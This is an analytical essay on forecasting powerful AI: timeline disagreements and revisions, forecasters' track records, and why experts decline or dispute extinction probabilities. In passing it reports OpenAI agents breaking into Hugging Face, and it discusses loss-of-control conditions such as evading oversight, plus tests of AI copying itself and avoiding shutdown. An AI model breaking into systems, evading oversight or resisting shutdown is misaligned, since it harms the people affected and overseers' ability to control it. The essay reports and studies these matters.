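An average of experts' forecasts can show wide uncertainty either because each expert is unsure of the date or because the experts disagree. Five experts might all think the date could fall anywhere from 2028 to 2060, or two might be sure of 2028 and three sure of 2060, in which case at least two must be wrong. Readers need to see the individual forecasts as well as the average to tell these cases apart.

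Ord's Forethought essay compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, made in 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord believes both that there is a real chance of upheaval within a few years and that it will more likely take ten or twenty. People with such similar uncertainty can still sound like opponents when one stresses the first point and another stresses the second.

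He also thinks lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason for each of them to widen their forecast. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* reported that giving weight to other people's views had slightly widened their distribution and moved their median later, but had also raised their probability for very early dates.

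This advice is strongest when the other experts know something the forecaster does not, and weaker when they haven't looked at the latest evidence, which may be true of many people who answered the older surveys. Agreement can also mislead. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 after reading the same METR study, so their new dates don't independently confirm one another.

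### Numbers that change on a second look

A published forecast can look more settled than the opinions behind it. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning he might well give different ones after thinking again.

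A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave early 2031 as their median for full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After going over the figures more carefully, they decided that the comment did not describe their views very accurately and moved to slightly later dates. They said the exchange showed how unstable their views were.

Models can be just as sensitive. A critic who writes under the name titotal found errors in the timelines model behind AI 2027. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the main correction would have pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. One forecaster admitted that the December 2025 model's results clashed with their intuitions and that they were mostly going with the model. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked, "if you don't have confidence in your thoughts, why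 should I?" The question is fair, but concealing the clash would not make a forecaster more reliable, and it would make the forecast harder to judge.

Some forecasters' dates have moved by decades within a few years. The AI Futures Project puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2018 figure is a reconstruction from his estimate of a 30% chance by 2040. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and moved earlier five times in a row, reaching 2031 by April 2025. A forecaster who responds fully to evidence should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go. Lifland's five moves in the same direction suggest that at least the early ones were too small.

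Opinion across the field also swings. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes how short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of that year, people pushed their dates back, to even later than they had been before those models. By the spring of 2026, many forecasters were moving their dates earlier again.

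Forecasters' confidence can also change while their dates stay about the same. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues barely moved their median dates but said that better modeling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown, so a reader who wants a real-world forecast also has to estimate the chance of one. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is then three-quarters of 60% plus one-quarter of 20%, which is 50%. A forecaster could consistently publish the 60% figure and still bet as though the chance were only 50%.

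Some slowdowns change the date only a little. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He suspected the group's model slightly underestimated this effect.

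The figure is so small because Anthropic is continuing its other research. Its staff and AI systems can spend the six weeks looking for better methods, and the postponed model will benefit from whatever they find.

Lifland expects more from "waiting periods", during which a company does not use a new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait as an experiment. He estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. If that rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. These delays add up because a company has to wait again for each new model, whereas postponing a single training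 run causes only one delay.

Nobody could confirm a delay of two or three days by watching what happens, because the arrival date is uncertain by years. The estimate is the difference between the arrival dates in two imagined futures, one with the postponement and one without. Many errors in the forecasting model would affect both dates equally and cancel out, so the difference can be more reliable than either date. But an error about the postponement itself would not cancel. If the new AI model were far more useful for research than its predecessor, for example, six weeks without it would cause a longer delay than Lifland calculated.

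### The record since early 2025

Todd published his scoring in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he found that things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
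| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
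| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Todd reports his own mistakes. Three of his formal forecasts were within his stated intervals or on course to be. The other two, on the mathematics and programming tests, were much too low, even though he was more bullish than most on both. His revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

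He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace it had reached in 2024 or return to its earlier, slower pace, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When ability grows steadily, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% in about the same time, but he had expected something more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

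The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

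Some groups did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the score Todd expected by the end of 2026. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. On the hacking test Cybench, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

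The Forecasting Research Institute's results also cast some doubt on Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters. In 2022 the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The tournament covered many subjects besides AI, so experts could still be more accurate on AI alone.

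Company leaders' predictions have sometimes missed substantially. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A reviewer in *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false when the six months were up. Commenters disagreed about whether Amodei had meant lines of code, which are easy to generate in bulk, or a share of the useful work. Without an agreed measure, both his supporters and his critics could claim to be right.

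People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Nicholas Carlini describes asking readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how highly the best AI system would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, although anyone could have answered "0 to 100". This error is separate from being too optimistic or too pessimistic, since a forecaster whose median is accurate can still make it.

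### Earlier misses in both directions

The field began with a forecast that was far too optimistic. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where artificial intelligence got its name, told the Rockefeller Foundation they hoped ten people working for two months would make "a significant advance" in areas that included machines' use of language and self-improvement, as quoted in Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. I. J. Good also wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. When Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts for a large charitable funder, he had met people who treated repeated hype as a reason to discount new predictions.

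Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known error that year, when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists in reading medical scans within about five years. The profession has continued to grow. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients.

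Hinton was partly right about the technology. He says US regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans. But he was wrong about what radiologists do all day and how hospitals would respond. A forecast that AI will automate research could be wrong in the same way if it is based on too narrow a view of what researchers do.

More recently, forecasters have usually expected slower progress than occurred. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

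Yet Scott Alexander judged experts' forecasts more favorably in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk article written after ChatGPT appeared. He checked the 2016 survey, which asked 352 AI researchers about 32 specific milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" as a whole. When he wrote, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. Experts can underestimate progress in one area of AI and still be accurate on average because they overestimate it in others.

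### Does the record carry over to superintelligence?

Todd's results give good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to slower progress, but they are weaker evidence about who forecasts well. Most of the questions depended on how fast general-purpose models improved after 2024, so six forecasts that were too low may reflect a single mistake. When progress is fast, people who always expect fast progress will score well even without special insight. Company leaders would also need to forecast well in a slow period to show that their success reflects more than optimism.

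Forecasters also did better on the economy than on AI itself. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, and finds it puzzling that there is so little sign of the second. Both predictions could still come true, but being right about one doesn't show that a forecaster can predict the other.

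Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after its publication. At 70% to 90% of that speed, the same events would take 37 to 47 months and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But the record so far is limited evidence for those dates, because it covers only the gradual build-up before the scenario's intelligence explosion, which begins in 2027. Whether that explosion happens depends on r, computing power and the time per cycle, none of which Todd's questions tested.

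Some harder tests of expert predictions are coming soon. Anthropic has predicted that very powerful AI will exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* proposes counting this prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research or any of the other kinds of work the prediction implies. Employees of AI companies should be able to tell fairly easily. The public might have to wait longer, because a company could be using its most powerful model internally without releasing it.

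## Who declines to give a probability of extinction, and what do they decline?

Most experts who are reluctant to put a probability on extinction still discuss the risk. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has no figure but thinks the risk is probably not negligible. Geoffrey Hinton gives a figure and calls it a gut feeling. Others object only when governments rely on such figures. Some of these people want AI development to slow down and others think the danger is exaggerated, so you can't infer much about how worried someone is from their refusal to give a number.

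People can decline in at least five ways. They may have no probability in mind, or have one and keep it private. They may describe the risk only in words, or with a range too wide to be much use. They may give a number but deny that it is a proper estimate. Or they may accept such numbers in private and academic work but object to their use in public policy.

| What the person does | Who, and when | What they said about the likelihood |
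|---|---|---|
| Has no probability | Hassabis, July 2025 | He has no p(doom) number |
| Has one but keeps it private | No named person on record | – |
| Uses only words | Barez, January 2026 | An open question |
| Uses only words | Ibrahim, August 2026 | Not zero |
| Uses only words | LeCun, reported September 2026 | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |
| Gives a number but disowns it | Hinton, September and October 2026 | 10% to 20%, from gut feeling |
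| Rejects the numbers only in policy | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, reposted October 2026 | Too unreliable for governments to use |

David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study of 25 AI researchers, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that "we need to stop AI now." The article includes no probability of extinction from him, but nothing in it suggests that the reporter asked for one, so it doesn't show that he declined to give one.

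Being unsure how much to worry is a separate position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He is still willing to reason with probabilities, and calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. He can calculate this without knowing the initial risk because the result depends only on the size of the reduction.

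### Hassabis has no number

In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom). "I don't have a P-Doom number," he replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He thought a number would imply precision that does not exist, and said he didn't know how other people arrived at theirs. But he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

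"Non-zero" rules out almost nothing, since one in a billion is not zero. "Non-negligible" is more informative because it rules out any risk small enough for a sensible person to ignore. Hassabis had therefore ruled out very low probabilities but declined to give a number.

He had given a different reason in early 2024. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he told the Hard Fork podcast that putting a probability on the risk was nonsense, because the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun showed that nobody knew. That reason would no longer apply if the experts came to agree, but his later worry about false precision would still apply if they agreed only on something vague.

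Hassabis does give rough numbers for other things. In the same interview with Fridman, he predicted that AI would have about ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and about ten times as fast. He also wanted perhaps ten times as much research on the risk, partly to define the dangers more precisely. So his position in 2025 was that nobody could give a good number yet, not that nobody ever could.

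### Words in place of numbers

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a similar answer in August 2026. She told Fortune that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more would be "just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Her answer doesn't make clear whether she has a guess she prefers not to share. She is just as wary of predictions of paradise, such as Elon Musk's claim that money won't matter by 2036.

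Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also answered in words rather than with a number. In January 2026 he told The Independent that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds if people don't work out how to make it safe. He called the timing and likelihood of this "an open question". He worried that AI's abilities were improving much faster than safety measures, and that people would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves.

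Barez's answer, "an open question," describes what the field knows, and he may or may not also have a personal estimate. A forecaster could call an election an open question and still give one candidate a 60% chance.

LeCun considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but Axios quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison sets an upper limit on his estimate only for readers who know how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

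Some of this public vagueness may hide firmer private views. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one former employee's account, and people can be afraid without having a probability in mind, so it does not establish that anyone is keeping a number secret.

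### Hinton's number and his disclaimer

Hinton gives a p(doom) but says nobody knows how to work one out. His best-known statement came in a BBC Newsnight interview, which NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* dates to September 9, 2026. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

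Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. He was judging someone else's number, which is a weaker commitment than offering his own.

He did give his own number that month, telling NDTV that the risk of AI causing catastrophic harm was 10% to 20%. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he called this more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. In October he gave the Guardian the same range for human extinction over the coming decades. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said in that interview that he was using the number to show that the danger was serious, not to make a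 prediction. He compared it to being told that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over, which would stop anyone from getting in.

On this account the number is mainly a warning, but its size still matters to Hinton, because he rejects 1%. If nobody can estimate the risk, he needs a reason for calling 1% foolish. His reason seems to be that people have never created beings more intelligent than themselves, so nobody should be confident that doing so is safe. That is a good reason to distrust a confident claim of 1%, but it is not a reason to prefer 10% to 3% or 40%. He bases that choice on his gut feeling.

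Hinton's most prominent critic is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang objected that a number isn't scientific just because it comes from a scientist. Hinton says much the same about his own figure. He answered on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of an unprecedented technology, and that Huang's confidence was therefore misplaced too.

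Huang himself gave a number in September, when he said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. His 0% is harder to defend than Hinton's range because, as I. J. Good recognized, no evidence can raise a probability from zero. The two men also disagree less than it seems, because Huang's figure stops at 2030 while Hinton's covers several decades. A person could think extinction extremely unlikely by 2030 and still put it at 15% by mid-century.

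### Objecting only to the use of numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the computer scientists who wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object only to governments relying on probabilities of extinction, because no validated method produces them. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in October 2026 because p(doom) had become so prominent in public debate.

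They like numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP forecasting panel. They also say they are not trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities, and are writing mainly for the policymakers who hear those probabilities. Someone could therefore agree with the whole essay and still privately have a p(doom) of 30%.

### What the International AI Safety Report says about likelihood

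*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best-known international assessment of AI's risks, gives no percentage for the likelihood of "loss of control". The report drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe.

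They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Because the scenarios vary in severity, up to the marginalization or extinction of humanity, even a precise probability of losing control would not be a probability of extinction.

Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions instead of giving a number. AI systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so. The researchers judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. Their report used evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

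The report describes this to policymakers as a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous". Other parts of the report include forecasts of AI's abilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, so it doesn't avoid numbers in general. The section on loss of control also lists a lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence.

The phrase "varies greatly" describes disagreement between experts, but not how unsure each expert is or whether most of their estimates are near one end of the scale.

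There may be no figure partly because a group that included both Hinton and Narayanan would have struggled to agree on one. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work; Hinton, Narayanan and Stuart Russell were senior advisers; and Kapoor was one of the writers.

The report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, so its wording is not evidence that Bengio or Russell personally declines to give a probability. Bengio warned in an October 2025 interview that AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

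### Refusal does not track optimism

Judging by their public statements, people who decline to give a probability of extinction are not generally less worried than people who give one.

| Attitude to the danger | Declines a number or disowns it | Gives a number |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Barez, Hinton | Irving: about 50%; Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade |
| Hopeful, but takes the risk seriously | Hassabis, Ibrahim | Musk: around 20% |
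| Dismissive | LeCun | Huang: 0% by 2030 |

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Musk, who expects AI and robots to make work optional, has put his p(doom) at around 20%, the top of Hinton's range.

People who differ about numbers can also support the same policies. Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Dario Amodei, who has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". By September 2026, Hassabis and Amodei had backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could keep up.

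Some critics reject the numbers but accept the danger. After Coxon resigned, an article on the political news site Talking Points Memo compared trading extinction probabilities to a late-night dorm conversation. It called extinction "a very real risk" but argued that people were putting probabilities on things they had no framework for assessing. The article drew on a post by Gary Marcus, who did not make that argument in the passage it quotes. Marcus called Coxon's view plausible and disagreed with him mainly about timing.

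Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, also objects to the term p(doom).

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, asked in September 2026 what a sensible estimate of the probability of extinction would look like. Forecasters usually define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true. He describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to address this problem by having AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. People can observe the smaller disasters, which may reveal something about the larger ones.

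Those AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Extinction would kill far more people, so their probability for it can't be higher. Hubinger's figure for extinction is more than twice their 2050 figure for a much smaller disaster, even though his period ends about 14 years sooner.

### The reasons people give

People who decline to give a number, and critics who share their doubts, offer several distinct reasons:

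- A number would suggest more precision than anyone has.
- Experts disagree so widely that nobody can claim to know.
- Nobody has created beings more intelligent than humans before, so there is no experience to base an estimate on.
- Any figure would be a guess.
- No validated method produces these numbers, and governments have to justify their policies to the public.
- Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event.
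- "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, so a single figure has no clear meaning.
- Exchanging numbers can take the place of discussing how to prevent a catastrophe.

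## Can a probability of human extinction from AI be justified?

A probability of extinction can state clearly and consistently what someone believes. But nobody has found a way to show that one figure is better founded than another, even when one is a hundred times the other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued in detail against relying on these figures. Defenders of the figures often accept that the evidence is thin, but argue that a rough number conveys more than a word like "possible".

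### Counting, deducing and guessing

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone who heard this would ask for evidence, because a percentage alone is no reason to believe the claim. They then consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. The cases counted are called the reference class. Choosing them always takes judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has noted that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced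 change of currency.

People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by looking at the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases indicates whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Data on deaths caused by AI so far would not help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that extrapolating from such data would give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

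The forecaster can also deduce a probability from a trusted model, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. They use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Together, these estimates give a probability for a catastrophe nobody has ever seen. No similar law connects an AI's abilities with what it would do or how governments would respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control that AI.

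Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities, which rest only on a forecaster's judgment, "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that a person can judge well without being able to explain how, and that a good record would then be a reason to trust them. But predicting many elections correctly doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings. They think extinction from AI is just as different from the events that forecasters have shown they can predict.

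These researchers object to forecasts of existential risk from AI, but not to forecasting in general. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. A sound method for estimating this risk could change their minds, though they don't expect to see one.

Their argument also limits their own claims. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Judging whether a policy raises or lowers a risk takes less evidence than putting a number on the risk, but still requires some. They also remark that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, so they too find it useful to compare these numbers.

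### How far apart the estimates are

| Who, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (661 answers) | The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (655 answers) | The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% |
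| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group, 2023 follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| "Skeptical" group, 2023 follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The first three rows come from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which each person saw at most one of these wordings. The answers aren't very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Limiting the question to 100 years should also lower the estimate, unless people think all the danger falls within that period, but the median stayed at 5%. Some people gave very high figures, which raised the averages to between 14% and 19%, much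 higher than the medians.

The way a question presents probabilities can greatly change the answer. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times apart, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events as examples. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the institute's staff thought experts would be less suggestible because most had already formed a view. A reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the answer a great deal.

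The tournament rows come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose AI results Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organizers paid participants for persuading others as well as for forecasting, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found speculation about how an AI might take over, but no quantitative models.

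The makeup of the two groups may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction from AI as a leading concern. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unrepresentative.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that participants' forecasts moved so little if they were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. It makes more sense if they were looking for confirmation on questions where the result would never embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

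A follow-up in April and May 2023 looked for the source of the disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. The skeptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not represent opinion in general.

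The two groups disagreed mainly about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI, which both thought about 90% likely by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

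The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even the answer to that question would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

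*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division among 111 AI experts. One cluster saw future AI as a tool that people could always turn off, and the other saw it as an agent that might resist. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, perhaps because learning these ideas makes people worry or because worried people seek them out. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit this figure.) Only about ten of the respondents worked on AI safety, and 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply.

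Combining estimates that differ this much does not help, because the result depends heavily on which average is used, even with no new evidence about AI. The ordinary average of the follow-up groups' 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while their geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving as equal steps, is about 1.5%.

### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Enough results will distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance by some date, another gives it 10%, and humanity survives past that date. The first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome favors the first by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put the chance that the first was right at about 52%.

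Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 independent results of this kind. If each forecast covered a decade, and the risk stayed the same from one decade to the next, that would take 320 years. Extinction would favor the second forecaster by ten to one, but nobody would be alive to observe it. People can therefore only ever observe evidence for the lower figure, and each result adds very little.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record on ordinary questions whether the forecaster habitually exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Showing with 95% confidence that F is the better forecaster would take about a hundred million questions under one standard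 scoring rule and a trillion under another.

Those totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If every question was about an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. With enough questions about rare dangers, researchers could therefore identify someone who exaggerates them in general. They still couldn't tell whether a person who is accurate about rare floods and bank failures is also accurate about superintelligence.

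Another method, reciprocal scoring, avoids waiting for the outcome by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but people can predict one another perfectly and still share the same mistake.

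### Risk, uncertainty and unknown discoveries

In 1921, two economists published books arguing that some questions have no well-founded probability. Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people can calculate the odds or learn them from experience, from "uncertainty", where they can do neither. John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't always tell which of two is larger. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper 20 years ahead as examples of uncertainty, writing, "We simply do not know." Extinction from AI seems to be uncertain in the same way.

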